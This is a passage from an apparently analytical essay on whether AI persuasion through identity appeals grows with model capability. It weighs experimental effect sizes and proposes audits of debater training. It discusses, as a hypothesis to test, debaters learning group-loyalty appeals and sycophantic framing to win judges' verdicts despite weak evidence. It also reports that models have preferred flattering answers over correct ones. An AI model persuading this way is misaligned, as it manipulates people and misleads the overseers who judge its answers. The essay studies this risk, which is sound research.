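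In the *Science* study, by contrast, imitating successful conversations barely helped, while selecting replies helped a lot. These results may not conflict, because the studies differ in many ways. The October study used short texts and the *Science* study used live conversations. The October study's Llama model also started from conspiracy websites rather than ordinary dialogue. GPT-4 did no better than neutral text in the October study, which is surprising given how persuasive similar models have been elsewhere. The researchers had not preregistered that study's analysis.

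The study leaves the main question about identity appeals open, because Dalmiere and colleagues personalised every model's texts and didn't count claims. The successful training stage may have taught the model to supply more facts, make better use of the reader's profile, or write better.

### The case that the risk stays minor

This case has three premises: identity appeals have small effects now, training for persuasion favours facts, and better models have more facts to offer.

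The evidence for small effects is fairly good. Personalisation added 0.43pp in the *Science* study, the norms prompt did no better than having no strategy, and a chatbot that claimed to share the listener's party gained little or nothing. The main weakness is that these results measure appeals as models have made them so far. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) cites research showing that language models appeal to logic more often than people do, and to support and trust less often. Models may improve at appeals they have rarely made. The norms prompt also told models to begin by establishing "shared community membership", which a chatbot in an anonymous survey can hardly do. Researchers have not yet run the two-by-two experiment with a live model.

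Some evidence supports the premise that training favours facts. Besides the reward-model results, Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to identify the 500 conversations in their data predicted to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt, training and use of personal data. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9pp, compared with 9.4pp on average, and contained 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6. About 30% of their claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share. But the analysis covered only strategies the researchers had supplied, and most of the reward model's gain remains unexplained. Nobody has tested whether a model free to use any strategy would come to rely on facts.

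Better models seem to have more facts to offer and to gain more persuasiveness from offering them. The information prompt was 1.9pp more persuasive than the other prompts with the August 2024 GPT-4o and 5.0pp more persuasive with GPT-4.5, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But Grok-3 made more claims than GPT-4.5 and was less persuasive, and in the American experiments GPT-5 was less persuasive when told to use facts.

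Even without those exceptions, the premise supports only the conclusion that identity appeals would make up a smaller share of a model's total effect. If facts become more persuasive and identity appeals stay the same, the appeals still add as much as before. The share matters to a campaigner choosing how to use a ten-minute conversation, but in a debate where both sides' facts cancel out, the amount the appeals add matters instead. No experiment has tested whether that amount shrinks as models improve.

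### The case that it grows

The opposing case rests on the diminishing returns of adding claims. If each doubling of claims adds about 2.6pp, as estimated earlier for the constrained AI, the thirteenth claim adds 0.30pp but the thirty-eighth adds only 0.10pp. An identity appeal worth 0.43pp would match one or two extra claims for a persuader already making 12, and four or five for one making 37. As models run out of useful claims to add, other tactics should become more attractive.

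On a logarithmic curve, though, a gain of 0.43pp always takes the same proportional increase in claims, about 12%. A model that can keep adding claims in that proportion can get the same gain without an identity appeal, so the argument that these appeals will matter more depends on a limit to how much a person can read. The hundredth fact about St Mary's may well exceed that limit. Identity appeals presumably have diminishing returns too, since saying "as a nurse" a fifth time is unlikely to help and may annoy the reader. No experiment has measured whether an identity appeal adds more after 100 facts than after ten.

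A second argument is that training rewards any advantage that remains, however small. Ordinary training may already do this. *I understand your perspective* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis of human preference data in which replies that matched people's views were more likely to be preferred. Both people and the models that predict their preferences sometimes chose a flattering answer over a correct one. A debater has to defend its assigned answer, so it can't simply agree with the judge, but it could present that answer as what people like the judge believe.

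In the earlier example, an identity appeal worth 1 point changed 2% of verdicts, which would raise an evenly matched debater's win rate from 50% to 52%. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 4,900 verdicts. Collecting that many is much easier with model judges than with human judges, so training could find tactics that work on models long before it finds tactics that work on people. These tactics may differ, because a model has no ward, town or party to be loyal to, although it may have learned to respond as if it did.

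Capability may also matter more when the judge already holds a view. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), models of different strengths tried to persuade other models. Only 6.3 percentage points separated the strongest persuader from the weakest when the model being persuaded had no opinion, but strength mattered more for changing an existing opinion. However, the paper attributes this to better arguments, which would be encouraging if it also held for human judges with partisan views.

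The best reply to the argument from training is that the opponent also learns to expose or copy the tactic. Nobody appears to have trained debaters with judges from a known group to find out whether the tactic would still give an advantage.

Models may also get better at working out who the listener is. An assistant that remembers years of conversations could know a person's job, town, church and political party without asking. Fewer wrong guesses would make identity appeals more effective on average. In the earlier invented example, where a correct guess adds 0.4pp and a wrong one subtracts 1.2pp, a model that guesses right 80% of the time gains 0.08pp on average, and one that guesses right 95% of the time gains 0.32pp.

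But guessing people's traits perfectly gains only 0.4pp. Better inference can at most match the effect of knowing people's real traits, which experiments have already roughly measured by giving those traits to models. To exceed that effect, long memory would have to provide something that a list of traits leaves out. The second donation experiment by Caffier and colleagues hints at this. They think its personalised posts did better because their writers resembled the intended readers, and such writers may know things about a group that its members would recognise and a questionnaire would miss. A model with long memory might pick up the same knowledge, but no experiment has compared one with a model that has only a short profile. Any comparison would also have to separate knowledge of the person's groups from knowledge of the person's reasons.

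Finally, people may come to associate particular AI systems with particular parties. The bias warnings cut persuasion by up to 28%, so if only one debater had a known party label, judges might discount its arguments before reading them.

That would be a penalty for seeming to be on the wrong side. No one has tested whether seeming to be on the right side brings a matching bonus. The penalty would make little difference in the usual form of AI debate, where two copies of the same model argue against each other, because a judge who distrusts the model's maker has equal reason to distrust both. The worry applies mainly to debates between rival companies' systems, or to judges who reject the whole procedure because they think it belongs to the other side.

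### Results that would separate the two cases

The most direct test is to repeat the two-by-two experiment with successive generations of models. Researchers would give an older and a newer model the same facts and have each argue with and without an identity appeal. If the appeal increases persuasion by the same amount or less with the newer model, the risk isn't growing with capability. If it increases persuasion more, and the number of claims is equal, the risk is growing and better facts can't explain why.

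This would take a large but feasible study. If final opinions varied as much as they did in the *Science* study, it would need about 8,000 people in each of four groups, or 32,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 1 percentage point between two model generations. Detecting a half-point change would require four times as many people.

As an easier first step, Hackenburg and colleagues could test their existing reward model without recruiting new participants. They could give it pairs of replies with identical facts, only one of which includes an identity appeal, and see which it scores higher. They could also use it to choose among drafts from all eight prompts, which they expect would make the replies more persuasive. If it consistently chose drafts from the information prompt, that would support the premise that training favours facts. However, the reward model was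 trained on replies from 2024 models, so it may undervalue kinds of appeal that those models made badly.

For AI debate, auditing what debaters learn would be a more informative test. Researchers could train one pair of debaters with Democratic judges, another with Republican judges and a third with a mixed panel, rewarding only wins. They would count identity appeals and claims at intervals during training. Counting alone isn't enough, because a debater could learn identity signals too subtle for the coders to recognise, or use obvious ones that have no effect.

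A second stage would partly address this. Editors would remove the identity appeals they could find from the transcripts, keep the facts, and show both versions to new judges from the same party. The fall in the debater's win rate would measure what those appeals contributed. Researchers could also show both versions to judges from the other party. If a debater trained on Democrats still wins much less often with Republicans after the editing, it has learned something specific to its audience that the editors missed, though this could include choosing better facts for that audience.

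If identity appeals are a minor risk, they should stay rare or removing them should change few verdicts, even when the debaters are more capable. If the risk is growing, appeals would become more common during training, and removing them would change more verdicts with each generation of models. If debaters defending the wrong answer rely on identity appeals more than those defending the right one, training has taught them to make up for weak evidence with group loyalty, and judges will be wrong more often as a result.
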